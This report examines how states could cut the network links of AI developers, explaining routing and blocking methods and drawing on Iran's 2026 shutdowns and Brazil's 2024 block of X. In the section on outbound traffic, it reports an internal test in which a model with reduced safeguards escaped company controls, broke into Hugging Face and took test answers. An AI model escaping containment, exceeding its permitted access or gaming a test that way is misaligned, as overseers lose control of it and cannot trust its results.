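# Cutting network connections as state leverage over AI developers and their services

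## How an AI service reaches its users and how a state can cut it off

A connectivity cutoff is any deliberate act that stops data passing between a network and the rest of the world. States usually impose one through orders to carriers, the companies that move data for others over cable or radio. An order that covers a whole country, a region or a type of access such as mobile data causes an internet shutdown, while one that names a single service and leaves the rest of the internet working causes a targeted block. Both are common. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, a December 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson, who tracks shutdowns with the digital rights group Access Now, reports 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 and at least 244 in 2025 by the time of writing. The essay uses "shutdown" broadly, for both the Taliban's two-day blackout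 of Afghanistan in September 2025 and Brazil's block of the social network X in 2024.

Most of these orders target a population. The case here is narrower and so far mostly hypothetical. A government wants an AI developer on its own soil, one whose AI does much of the research, to stop something or accept a condition. The questions are whether cutting the network links of the developer's data centers would isolate its systems from customers, markets and outside machines, and whether the threat of a cutoff would make the developer obey.

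### The path of one request

Suppose someone in Madrid uses a phone to send a question to a chatbot that runs in a data center in Virginia. The phone has only the service's name, so it first looks up the numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then splits the question into small packets, each carrying that address, and sends them to the user's access provider, the company that sells the internet connection.

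The access provider runs one of the many separate networks, called autonomous systems, that make up the internet. *Guidelines for creation, selection, and registration of an Autonomous System (AS)* (Hawkinson and Bates, 1996) defines an autonomous system as a connected group of address blocks with a single, clearly defined routing policy, whoever operates them. Each system has a number. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has AS399358, and IPinfo's directory page *AS399358* lists 512 addresses of the older IPv4 type as the company's own.

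Routers at the edges of these networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach. For traffic to flow from network Y to network X, as Hawkinson and Bates explain, X has to announce its addresses to Y, and Y has to accept the announcement and use it. Traffic from X to Y requires the same steps with the roles reversed. Almost all applications need traffic in both directions, so either network can break the connection by withholding its announcements or ignoring its neighbor's.

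Few access providers connect directly to every network their customers want to reach, so most buy transit, which is paid carriage to the whole internet. They also peer, which means exchanging traffic directly with another network. Peering reaches only the two networks and their own customers (WIK, *Competitive conditions on transit and peering markets*). Many networks peer at an internet exchange, a site where they all plug into shared equipment. BEREC (2024), the body of European telecom regulators, asked access providers how traffic reached them in the autumn of 2023. Peering agreed between two networks brought 35% of what end users received. For the providers with the most incoming traffic, transit brought 32% and caches brought 27%. Caches are servers inside the provider's own network where content companies keep copies of popular material.

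Caches do little for an AI service because a chatbot has to compute each answer, whereas a film is the same for every viewer. Delivery networks can reduce delay, according to *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025), but the core processing stays on remote machines. If a carrier cuts the long-distance path to those machines, users may lose the chatbot but still be able to watch a film stored in a nearby cache.

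Developers still put such delivery networks in front of their services. Cloudflare, one of the largest, serves about 20% of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025 its network failed for about five and a half hours. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that ChatGPT went down and that Claude and the website of New Jersey's public transport system had trouble. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the failure to a change in the permissions of one of Cloudflare's database systems. A delivery network can therefore take an AI service offline by accident, and presumably on a state's order too, at least until the developer routes its traffic around the network.

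The last stretch often runs over a private backbone, which is long-distance fiber that a cloud or AI company owns or leases for its own traffic. BEREC notes that large content companies have invested increasingly in their own infrastructure. This leaves fewer outside carriers on the path and makes it harder for a state to avoid dealing with the backbone's owner.

The request waits in the data center until chips are free. The chips then run the model on the request, a step called inference, using the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The answer travels back to Madrid, possibly through different networks from those that carried the request.

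For *WANSpec* (2026), researchers sent requests from seven regions of Amazon's cloud to copies of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in six regions. They took 40 measurements every 15 minutes for three days, timing how long the first piece of each answer took to arrive. Nearby copies were usually fastest, but a distant copy sometimes answered sooner because the wait at a busy nearby site was longer than the extra travel time to another continent. The evidence is thin, since it covers three days and one small, old model, but it suggests that a developer with copies of its model abroad, and spare chips to run them, could move customers away from a disconnected data center without slowing them down much.

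### What else crosses a developer's links

Asad Ramzanali told a US Senate subcommittee that data centers depend on fiber as well as on electricity and water, and that fiber gets less attention in policy debates (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Fiber carries customers' requests, but a developer also needs network connections to take payments and deal with banks and investors. If it rents computing in other companies' data centers, it has to send data and sometimes model weights there. Its staff log in from offices and homes, and its engineers download outside software and training data.

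The models also send traffic out. Anthropic's *IP addresses*, a page of technical documentation, lists separate addresses for outbound requests, such as when Claude uses a tool on someone else's server. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* does the same for requests that OpenAI's products make to customers' services. Some outbound traffic is unplanned. Ramzanali describes an internal test at OpenAI in which a model with deliberately reduced safeguards got past the company's controls, reached the internet and broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face to get the test answers. A government worried about such an event would want a cutoff to contain the models, regardless of the effect on sales.

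These flows do not all use the same network connection. The finance department can pay bills from an office connection or a phone while the data center is offline. An order that stops customers' requests may therefore not stop payments, so a government has to know which flow it wants to stop before it picks a method.

### Four ways to cut the path

In a route withdrawal, an operator stops announcing a set of addresses, and other networks then have no path to them. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes states doing this to whole regions, and calls disconnection perhaps the crudest censorship technique and also the most effective. To cut off one developer this way, a state must get the network that announces the developer's addresses to stop, or get every neighboring network to stop accepting them. Hawkinson and Bates treat connecting to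 more than one provider as almost the only good reason to have an autonomous system, so a developer with its own autonomous system probably has several carriers, and a single carrier that ignores the order can keep it online. A withdrawal applies to blocks of addresses and takes down everything inside them. The operator can easily reverse it by announcing the addresses again, and the paths normally return within minutes.

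False route announcements can also divert traffic, but they are harder to control. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to keep Pakistanis off YouTube by announcing false routes to YouTube's addresses. The routes leaked abroad and YouTube went down worldwide. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) puts the outage at about two hours, the time network operators around the world needed to make their routers ignore the false routes.

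Null routing leaves the announcements in place, but a router on the path discards the traffic. The carrier that runs the router has to act, and the traffic of other carriers is unaffected. Because the addresses are still announced, though, other networks keep sending packets to be discarded until the developer stops announcing its addresses through that carrier. An operator can block a single address, but this also blocks everything else that shares it. Hall and colleagues report that China once dropped all traffic to the code-hosting site GitHub for three days because of one repository. The carrier can undo the block by deleting a line of configuration, and the target can often escape it nearly as easily by moving to a new address and changing one DNS record.

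Filtering targets one service by its name or published addresses. Access providers usually do it, close to the user. Their DNS servers can return a false address or none. Their equipment can also read the site's name, which browsers often send unencrypted when opening a secure connection, and drop the connection if the name is on a list. AI developers publish information that a ministry could turn into a blocklist within hours. OpenAI lists the domain names that ChatGPT needs so that corporate IT departments can let them through. Anthropic publishes its addresses and promises not to change them without notice. Its IPv4 blocks for incoming connections contain 1,536 addresses.

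A state that relied on these lists to block an AI service could disrupt unrelated businesses and still miss some of the service's users. OpenAI's list includes domains of the mail company SendGrid and the customer-support company Intercom, which other businesses also use. According to Anthropic's *IP 地址*, the Chinese version of its address page, customers who reach Claude through Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud connect to Amazon's addresses. Blocking only Anthropic's own addresses would miss these customers, and blocking Amazon's would also disrupt many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

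Filters are easy to lift and fairly easy to get around. When Turkey blocked Twitter through DNS in March 2014, users switched to other DNS servers and Twitter grew more popular, until Turkish providers blocked its addresses as well. Whitelisting is a stricter form of filtering in which carriers block everything except approved users or services. In 2020, Iran used a version that allowed three protocols on certain ports and cut any connection it could not identify. More importantly for leverage over developers, a filter at access providers covers only users inside the country, so a developer keeps its customers abroad.

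The last method is to disconnect the developer physically, by unplugging its connection in the building where it meets the carrier or by cutting the cable. This requires people on site with access to the equipment or the ground above the fiber, and it stops all traffic on the link, including that of any other customers who share it. A technician can plug a connector back in immediately, but a cut cable needs a repair crew. Schneier and Rosson point out that a country with two cables to the outside world is easy to shut down, while a shutdown in the United States would be hard to enforce because it has many varied networks. Similarly, a building can keep some traffic moving if one fiber route survives.

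### Carriers, host and developer

A state can order the carriers, the host or the developer itself to cut off an AI service. Carriers are an attractive choice because they can act without the developer's consent. But Barnes and colleagues argue that blocking inside the network works only in a fairly narrow set of circumstances, since both ends of the connection have reason to evade it and the tools for evasion improve over time.

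The host is the company that owns the machines, often a cloud provider such as Amazon. Hall and colleagues note that a state can seize servers on its territory or, where the service runs on virtual machines with no fixed location, require the hosting provider to prevent access. A host can do more than a carrier, because it can switch off the computers as well as the connection. If the host is a domestic company with data centers abroad, an order may also reach copies of the model that domestic carriers cannot disconnect. But some developers own their data centers, so the state has no separate host to pressure.

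An order to the developer is the most precise way to cut off a service, and the best in engineering terms. Barnes and colleagues say that whoever wants to block a service should disable it at the server. The developer can turn off one model, or cut off one group of customers, and leave everything else running. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 went to the developer. Such an order works only if the developer obeys it. The state has little reason to cut cables, or to turn to the carriers and the host, unless the developer refuses.

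### Denial and coercion

Calling a cutoff "leverage" can mean either denial or coercion. Denial stops the developer from doing something, such as serving customers or letting its models reach outside machines, whether or not it agrees. Coercion harms the developer until it complies. A cutoff can succeed at one and fail at the other. A data center without outside links can't sell anything, which may hurt the developer badly, but the chips inside can still exchange data with each other.

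Denial is a matter of engineering, and the test is whether the traffic stops. For coercion the test is a comparison of losses. Let L be what the developer loses for each day offline, T the number of days it expects the cutoff to last, p the probability it gives to the state carrying out the threat, and C the cost of complying. The developer should give in if

p × L × T > C.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would lose $100 million a day offline and estimates that complying would cost $5 billion. If it is certain the state will cut it off and expects the cutoff to last 30 days, refusing would cost $3 billion, so it refuses. If it expects 60 days, refusing would cost $6 billion, so it should comply. But if it then sees only an even chance that the state will act, the expected loss falls back to $3 billion, so it again has reason to refuse.

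A cutoff also harms the state, and that harm determines p and T. Hall and colleagues observe that a government that disconnects its own network loses the benefits of the global internet and angers its citizens, and that such disconnections are rarely a long-term solution. Cutting off one developer should do the state far less harm, but it still deprives domestic businesses, and perhaps government offices, of models they rely on. A developer that knows this will expect the state to relent, so the threat works only if the state can bear its own losses long enough for the developer to believe T.

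Coercion also depends on the state being able to restore the connection, and on the developer trusting it to do so. A developer that expects to stay disconnected either way gains nothing by complying. Route withdrawals, null routes and filters therefore suit a threat better than cutting a cable, because they are easier to reverse. If the state's aim is to deny the service rather than to coerce the developer, slow repair is an advantage.

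C is the hardest term to estimate, and for this developer it could be very large. If its AI does much of the research, its managers may believe that a few more months of work are worth more than all the sales they would lose in that time. A demand to stop that research would then fail the test at almost any plausible L, and denial would be the government's only remaining option.

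## Iran's two nationwide shutdowns in 2026

Iran cut almost all of its roughly 90 million people off from the foreign internet twice in the first half of 2026, first during mass protests and then during a war. Both shutdowns were denial rather than coercion, because the government wanted to stop people communicating, not to make a company give in. They are still useful here because outside researchers measured them closely and because a single company connected nearly all Iranian networks to the rest of the world, which gave the state an unusual advantage.

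### 8 January, hour by hour

Protests over inflation and food prices began in late December 2025, and at first the state interfered with the internet only locally. Filter Watch, a digital rights project that tracks internet controls in Iran, collected reports of mobile data cuts and slow fixed lines around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and its universities. Some of the interference was visible from abroad in Cloudflare's traffic data. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that the share of requests on the mobile network Irancell using HTTP/3, a recent protocol for loading web pages, fell from as much as 40% to 5% on 31 December.

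The national shutdown began at 11:42 UTC on 8 January, mid-afternoon in Tehran, when the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) started withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer type of internet address. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, dates this step from the records of Kentik, a network-monitoring company. Few Iranians can have noticed it, since Kentik normally sees less than 1% of the data going into Iran travel over IPv6. By 11:50, according to Belson, Iranian networks had stopped announcing 98.5% of their IPv6 space. Filter Watch thinks the state wanted to push everyone onto IPv4, which its inspection equipment handles better. That motive is plausible, but the withdrawal can't have caused the blackout, because most traffic continued for almost five more hours.

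IPv4 traffic started to fall at 16:30 UTC, which was 20:00 in Tehran. Half an hour later, Cloudflare was receiving nearly 90% less traffic from Iran, and by 18:45 it was receiving almost none. At 19:00, TIC dropped the Russian state carrier Rostelecom and some of its other transit providers, along with every network it peered with free of charge. Yet most of Iran's IPv4 routes stayed up. Madory reproduces a reading from IODA, an outage monitor at Georgia Tech, showing about 98% of the country's IPv4 space still visible after the traffic had gone.

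Filter Watch's *Total Blackout* (2026) reports that, along with the foreign links, the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards of trusted users stopped working, and it calls the shutdown a calculated operation. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) cites a different view from Project Ainita, another group that studies Iran's networks. Ainita thought the shutdown looked rushed because it took down services that the state had kept running during a shutdown in 2025. Later events fit Ainita's view better, since the state began restoring domestic services within about ten days and left some of them running throughout the second shutdown.

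Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, domestic platforms on the 17th and Google Search on the 18th. Most foreign traffic did not return until the 27th, when Kentik still saw about a quarter of the usual volume. Researchers disagree about when the shutdown ended. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) counts about ten days, up to the first signs of recovery, while others count to 25 January. By 12 February traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level.

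### The second shutdown, February to May

The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that traffic dropped sharply from 07:00 UTC, to well under 1% of its previous level. By 5 April, the monitoring group NetBlocks was calling it the longest nationwide shutdown on record in any country, according to Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*.

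The shutdown ended on 26 May, the day after President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered access restored, according to DW, which cited Iranian sources. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic climb on 26 May to 40% of the year's peak, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, found that traffic later reached 90% of its pre-shutdown level and then settled near 59%. In August, users in several cities again reported connections too slow to open Google, according to Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026).

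### Why one order was enough

Iran has hundreds of autonomous systems, many of them owned by private companies, but nearly all reach the outside world through TIC. The only other sizeable gateway belongs to IPM, a research institute that brought Iran its first internet connection in the 1990s and now mainly serves universities. IPM has its own foreign connections, but the state controls and censors it as well. When several universities came back online for a few hours on 9 January, they connected through IPM.

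The Supreme National Security Council therefore had to give its order to TIC, and TIC could carry it out without help from the hundreds of networks behind it. The state still wanted the mobile operators' cooperation. It forced out the chief executive of Irancell, who had disagreed with the authorities about the technical method, according to Filter Watch's industry sources. His replacement had close ties to the defense ministry.

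TIC's choice of method also mattered, because discarding traffic lets the state keep a chosen bank or official online, which it cannot do after withdrawing the network's routes. Egypt withdrew its routes in January 2011 and, as Madory recalls, became completely unreachable. Iran relied mainly on the same method in November 2019, when a rise in fuel prices set off protests, though IODA found that Iranian providers went offline at quite different times and by different means.

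Iran spent the years in between learning to impose shutdowns with less damage to its economy. During the protests of 2022, it switched off mobile data at night for about two weeks but left fixed lines running, which kept offices working. During its war with Israel in June 2025, it blocked foreign traffic without withdrawing routes.

Anonymous, Niere and colleagues happened to be testing Iranian censorship from a rented server inside the country that month. In *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, they report that the state had started blocking two protocols almost completely before they lost access to the server on 18 June. They suggest that people who watch for such changes could predict a shutdown. An AI developer that monitored its own traffic might get a similar warning, at least if its government prepared in stages as Iran's did.

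### What outside measurements found

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026), the most detailed study so far, combines three kinds of data. Daily scans by the company Censys gave the number of Iranian hosts, meaning machines that respond when contacted from outside the country. Snapshots of BGP announcements from 2019 to 2026 gave the share of Iran's address blocks that other networks could still find a route to. The researchers also probed one address in each of 4,417 announced blocks from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York.

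Censys detected about 935,000 Iranian hosts before the first shutdown and about 19,000 on 24 January, a fall of 98%. In the second shutdown the count settled at 10,000 to 11,000, roughly 1% of the starting level. Throughout this period, between 80% and 88% of Iran's IPv4 blocks stayed announced in BGP, about the same share as in ordinary times, so BGP announcements alone would not have revealed the shutdowns. In 2019, by contrast, the share dropped from 85% to 55%.

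In April the probes got no answer from about 97% of the blocks, and the rate was nearly the same from all five cities. On 26 May about 430 blocks changed state within 18 hours, and probes from all five cities again showed the same change. The share of announced blocks moved by only 0.2 percentage points. This is hard to explain unless someone changed a setting at a central point.

The paper describes that setting as null routing, but its probes could not distinguish a null route from a firewall that drops packets. Cloudflare describes it as filtering. The difference matters little to the people cut off, but it affects how precisely the state can choose what to let through.

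They date the start of the second shutdown to 1 March, when 99% of the hosts in the Censys data stopped responding, although they see smaller losses on 28 February. This is why they count 86 days and Ohlsen counts 88.

After each shutdown the Censys count rose to more than three million, about 3.6 times its level before the crisis. The researchers suspected that most of these machines didn't exist, so they queried every address in 20 affected blocks. From four of the five cities, about 93% of the addresses answered, all with an identical 46-byte reply. Some of the replies came from addresses that cannot belong to any device, so equipment at the gateway was evidently forging them. A government that relied on a single kind of scan to check whether a cutoff was holding could mistake forged replies like these for connected machines.

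Some Iranian networks seemed unaffected. Heywood and Martins (2026), in *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured*, found the cloud company Arvan at 103% of its earlier footprint in April, while the largest fixed-line provider was at 0.3%. They linked this to a government scheme that gave chosen sectors foreign access. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka explain Arvan's case better. They found that about 98% of the routes to it ran through foreign networks and never touched TIC, so it needed no exemption.

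SabaIdea, which runs the video site Aparat, had fifteen address blocks. Ten were connected to the global internet through TIC and lost that connection. The other five, which used a British-based delivery network, stayed online. TIC could not have discarded traffic to those five without also disrupting the delivery network's other customers.

### Approved services and approved users

Iran could keep foreign traffic off for months because it had built the National Information Network, which connects Iranian users to Iranian services. Madory, who mapped the network with a colleague in 2012, found that it used private addresses, to which routers on the public internet do not forward traffic. On 12 January the state broadcaster published a list of "essential" sites available on the network, including search engines, maps, news agencies and messaging apps.

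The state then added foreign services to the list of permitted ones, one by one. By late January, according to Filter Watch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026), the list included Google, Bing, Gmail, the app stores, PlayStation, GitHub and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked, and WhatsApp, which Iranians could use before the protests, was now largely blocked too.

Under a separate system for individuals, officials and loyalists had "white" SIM cards with unrestricted access. In January, access was uneven even among state media. Factnameh's *Who Had Access to the Internet During the Shutdown?* examined 50,000 posts from 48 Telegram news channels and found that the official news agency IRNA had lost its connection, while Filter Watch notes that outlets close to the security services, such as Fars and Tasnim, never stopped posting. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The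 Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found that during the war, approved accounts posted steadily on X while most Iranians could not reply.

The authorities first tried giving businesses supervised access. A merchant could go to the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, show a business card, register a device's address and sign a promise not to misuse the connection. It worked only in certain parts of the building. "Internet Pro", a paid service for approved groups such as doctors, professors and members of the Chamber, came later. Filter Watch (2026) reports that users often got a fixed internet address, which makes their activity easy to trace, and that in early April three users could open WhatsApp but not Telegram. One customer told AFP he had paid about $11 for his first 50 gigabytes.

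People without approval paid far more. Before the war, a gigabyte through a circumvention tool cost around 100,000 rials, according to *The price of access*, and during the shutdown sellers asked 4 to 7 million for open access. Some skilled users tunneled foreign traffic through approved addresses. These ways around the approved lists were expensive, and most people could not use them.

Russia has also used approved lists since 2025, during shutdowns of mobile data. The two countries may have learned from each other directly. Global Voices' *Iran's digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) cites a *Foreign Policy* analysis according to which Russia helped Iran set up its system of managed access. A government could use such a list to block requests from an AI developer's customers while leaving open, say, a channel for safety inspectors.

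### Starlink

People got around the gateway mainly through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink's signal goes straight from a dish to a satellite, so TIC has nothing to switch off. Activists had been smuggling dishes into Iran since 2022, and Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate of about 50,000, or one for every 1,800 people. Many owners shared their connections, and Filter Watch says this gave thousands of people access in January. Bloomberg reported on 13 January that Starlink had made the service free for Iranians.

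Iran responded by jamming the satellite frequencies with radio noise. Heavy jamming began around 11 January. In some places users lost up to 80% of their packets at times, while elsewhere the service worked more or less normally. Aceto and colleagues took these figures from other reports and did not measure the jamming themselves, so 80% is best read as a bad case rather than an average. A connection that loses 80% of its packets is close to useless for a video call, though a short text message may still get through after many attempts.

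The state also targeted Starlink dishes with purpose-built jammers, criminal penalties and door-to-door seizures, according to the analyst Dinah van der Geest, quoted in The National (2026). Madory mentions a recent law that treats using Starlink as espionage, punishable by death. Iran's diplomatic efforts achieved less. It had complained since 2023 to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. In November 2025 the agency's board urged Norway, which shares responsibility for Starlink's registration, to have the service in Iran disabled, but the board cannot enforce its decisions and Starlink kept operating.

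Satellite links kept some news coming out of Iran but could not replace the country's internet connection. A data center has different needs from a household with a dish, but it too would have to keep its antennas where the state could find and jam them.

### What the shutdowns cost

Estimates of the cost vary widely. On 26 January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said the blackout was costing the economy about 5 trillion tomans a day. Filter Watch gives no method for this number, and its total of 90 trillion is the daily figure multiplied by 18 days. Particle.news' *Iran's Internet Blackout Persists as Monitors Flag Shift to Whitelist Access*, a summary of other outlets' reports, says a deputy minister put the loss at $2.8 million to $4.3 million a day and NetBlocks put it above $37 million.

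The last two figures differ by about a factor of ten, and the minister's is nearer to the higher one. At a market exchange rate of about 140,000 tomans to the dollar, 5 trillion tomans is roughly $36 million. Such estimates depend heavily on what one counts. Lost online revenue overstates the loss to the economy, because a shop that loses a sale on Monday may make it on Friday, and a customer may pay in cash instead. But a daily figure leaves out the businesses that close for good.

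Filter Watch argues that economic losses pushed the state to relent in January. It says that about 10 million people depended on the digital economy for their living and that online businesses could survive only some 20 days without a connection. The government restored part of the service within that time, but it kept the second shutdown going for more than four times as long. It probably accepted higher losses because it was at war, and the approved lists and Internet Pro probably reduced those losses. A government's behavior in one crisis is therefore a poor guide to how long it would carry out a threat to cut off a developer in another.

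### Technology firms and AI services

Evidence on Iran's technology companies is limited. A single activist claimed that the online retailer Digikala laid off 2,000 people during the second shutdown, and IranWire says Digikala had not responded. According to DW, start-ups and technology companies were among the groups that could pay for Internet Pro. This gave some of them a way to keep working, but it also made their connection depend on staying in the state's favor.

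The January list is the clearest evidence of how Iran treated AI services. Within about three weeks of cutting nearly every foreign link, the government allowed ChatGPT and GitHub back while still blocking the main social networks. It most likely approved both because businesses needed them. GitHub had also stayed reachable through an approved address in June 2025, and Iranians used it to tell each other about that shutdown. It is unclear whether Iranian firms could use ChatGPT or other AI services between March and May.

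All of these firms were customers of foreign AI. Their experience provides some evidence of how a country's businesses are affected when the state cuts off an AI service, but little evidence of how a large AI developer would cope with losing its own connection.

### What does not carry over

Iran's shutdowns worked because its networks shared a route out of the country. Iran has many networks, and Censys could see hosts in 554 Iranian autonomous systems on 5 January. In a country where thousands of networks buy transit from competing carriers, and many have foreign links of their own, no single company could do what TIC did. The government would need to order every carrier with a foreign link to cut it, have the legal power to enforce the order, and check that each carrier obeyed.

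Ordering several carriers at once can work if there are few of them and they depend on state licenses. Uganda's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 on 13 January 2026, two days before an election, and Cloudflare saw traffic disappear at about that time. The operators later faced lawsuits over the suspension. Iran had more difficulty in 2019, when it left more of the work to individual providers and the route withdrawals went on for several days.

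A national gateway is also in the wrong place to isolate a domestic AI developer. It sits between the country and the rest of the world, but many of an American developer's customers are in the United States, and their requests don't need to cross a border. To isolate the developer, the state would have to cut the links around its data centers. That could be easier than a national shutdown, because the difficulty would depend on the number of carriers serving those buildings, not the number of networks in the country. But one missed carrier could keep the developer online, just as one foreign network kept a third of SabaIdea's address blocks online.

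## Blocking one service until its owner gives way: X in Brazil and Grok in Southeast Asia

A government without a national gateway can still close its own market to a single service, as long as most access providers obey the order. The rest of the internet keeps working, so the block does the country little harm and the government can keep it up for weeks. Brazil blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, from the end of August to October 2024. This was coercion, because the aim was to make X obey Brazil's courts, and X did give way. But the court had also fined X and frozen bank accounts, so X's compliance can't be attributed to the block alone.

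### What the court demanded

Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, wanted X to block certain users, but X resisted. Most of those users were far-right activists and allies of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*. On 17 August 2024, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. It said Brazilians could still use the service. The closure left X with no one in Brazil to answer to the court. Moraes gave Musk and his companies 24 hours to name a new representative, and they let the deadline pass.

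Moraes ordered the block on 30 August. In the vote that put the order before his colleagues, Moraes (2024) lists the conditions for lifting it: X had to obey every order in the case, pay its fines and name a representative. The head of Anatel, the telecom regulator, had to act on the order immediately and report back within 24 hours. Moraes also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $8,900, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's destination by relaying the traffic through another computer.

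The first version of the order also gave Apple, Google, backbone operators and access providers five days to obstruct X, and told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores. Moraes suspended these demands the same day, explaining that X or Musk might still comply and that he wanted to spare other companies needless trouble. The instruction to Anatel stood, so providers still had to block X, but their orders now came from the regulator.

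Moraes ordered the block because he thought everything else had failed. He called the daily fines and the earlier demands for a representative "totally useless". X's Brazilian subsidiary had also told the court that it could neither run the platform nor decide whether to obey an order. The court could punish the subsidiary, but nobody there could remove an account. The court had no way to make X disable anything at the server, where engineers would prefer to block a service.

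### Many providers, each with its own method

Brazil has thousands of internet providers, from national mobile operators to firms that serve one town. Anatel passed the order to them and let each choose how to carry it out. Volunteers for the OONI project test from their own devices whether websites are blocked. In *Brazil blocked Twitter/X*, Yachmeneva used their data and found persistent signs of blocking from 31 August on more than 25 of the tested networks, including large ones such as Vivo and TIM. On some networks, connections to X's addresses timed out. On others, the provider's DNS server answered that the site did not exist, or sent users to an address pointing back to their own device.

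This kind of block can work even if some internet providers disobey. A provider that ignores the order keeps X available only to its own customers, so the state can enforce the order against it later. A state isolating a data center can't wait, because a single carrier is enough to keep the data center online.

The block was also incomplete. The data company Bites, cited in *Musk's X skirts Brazil ban and returns to some users* (Hughes and Ortutay, 2024), counted 939,000 posts from Brazil on 17 September, more than two weeks into the block. Most of the people posting were presumably using VPNs. Hughes and Ortutay knew of no fines against them, and Brazil's bar association had objected to the fines. Still, a social network needs a large audience more than it needs its most determined users, and X could not earn much from showing advertisements to people who appeared to be in another country.

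### Starlink refuses, then obeys

Starlink, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX, was the only carrier known to have openly refused to block X. Moraes had frozen Starlink's Brazilian accounts in the last week of August to cover X's fines, which had passed $3 million, because he held that Musk controlled both companies. Some legal experts doubted this reasoning, since SpaceX and X were separate businesses with different shareholders. Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, said Starlink's lawyers had told him the company would not block X until the court released the accounts, Bernama reported.

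*Starlink reverses stance, begins blocking X in Brazil* (Barreto, 2024) dates Starlink's refusal to 1 September and its reversal to 3 September, when the company's accounts were still frozen. In between, a panel of the court had unanimously upheld the block, which showed that Moraes had the support of other justices. Starlink also had more than 250,000 customers in Brazil to lose, by its own count, and a member of Anatel's board told the Associated Press that the regulator could eventually have seized equipment from the company's 23 ground stations there.

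Brazil could threaten Starlink's property. Iran had no such leverage over the company, which operates there without a license, and had to jam the signal and hunt for dishes. Brazil also demanded little, since blocking one website did Starlink almost no harm, except perhaps by displeasing its owner.

### The return of X on 18 September

On 18 September many Brazilians found that X worked again without a VPN. By late afternoon Bites had counted more than two million posts, over twice the previous day's total.

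X was moving its traffic from Fastly, a delivery network, to Fastly's competitor Cloudflare. Users now connected to Cloudflare's addresses, but the internet providers' blocklists still held the old ones. Axios' *X calls return to Brazil amid ban "inadvertent"* (2024) quotes a Brazilian association of internet providers, which explained that providers could not simply add the new addresses because they changed constantly and banks and large internet platforms also used them. David Nemer, an anthropologist of technology at the University of Virginia, thought it would be impossible to order providers to block all of Cloudflare, because thousands of Brazilian companies depended on it.

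X and Anatel disagree about whether X did this on purpose. X called the restoration "inadvertent" and said it had needed a new supplier because the shutdown in Brazil had affected its service across Latin America. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called it a coincidence. CCStartup's *Musk dodged Brazil's X ban by coincidence, says Cloudflare CEO* (2024), which carries his interview with TechCrunch, reports that Cloudflare had won the contract some months earlier. In a statement quoted in Congresso em Foco's *Alexandre de Moraes multa X e Starlink em R$ 5 milhões*, Anatel described a deliberate attempt to disobey the court. Prince's account is plausible, since large companies don't change suppliers overnight, although X could have warned Anatel of the change.

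Cloudflare then helped to restore the block. Anatel credited the company and the telecom providers with identifying how X had come back (Agência Brasil, 2024). Cloudflare presumably moved X's traffic to addresses that providers could block without affecting its other customers. Moraes also ordered Anatel to act against the Cloudflare, Fastly and EdgeUno servers that let X evade the suspension (JURIST, *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order*, 2024), and he threatened X with a fine of more than $900,000 a day. X went offline again on 19 September (*X goes offline again in Brazil*, 2024).

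If Cloudflare had refused, Anatel would have had to choose between letting X back in and disrupting Brazilian banks. A government trying to block an AI developer that uses the same kind of delivery network would face the same choice.

### How much of this was the block?

The court used several overlapping kinds of pressure, but they began and ended at different times, which gives some idea of what each achieved.

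Fines alone achieved almost nothing, since X had no office left in Brazil and showed no sign of paying. Freezing accounts let Brazil collect the money without X's agreement. On 11 September, Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from X and Starlink to the national treasury, and he then released the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts following R$18.35 M transfer* (2024). But X still had no representative in Brazil, and seizing money could not force it to remove users.

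By the middle of September, the state had collected the old fines and unfrozen the accounts, but it was still blocking X. Within about two weeks, X had named a representative. This is the best evidence that the block mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because X also faced the threat of the new daily fine in those two weeks. That threat was more credible than it had been in August, because the court had just shown that it could collect a fine by taking money from Starlink. The block was probably the main reason X gave way, since it was the only pressure that took away X's audience, but a court with no bank accounts to freeze might have waited much longer.

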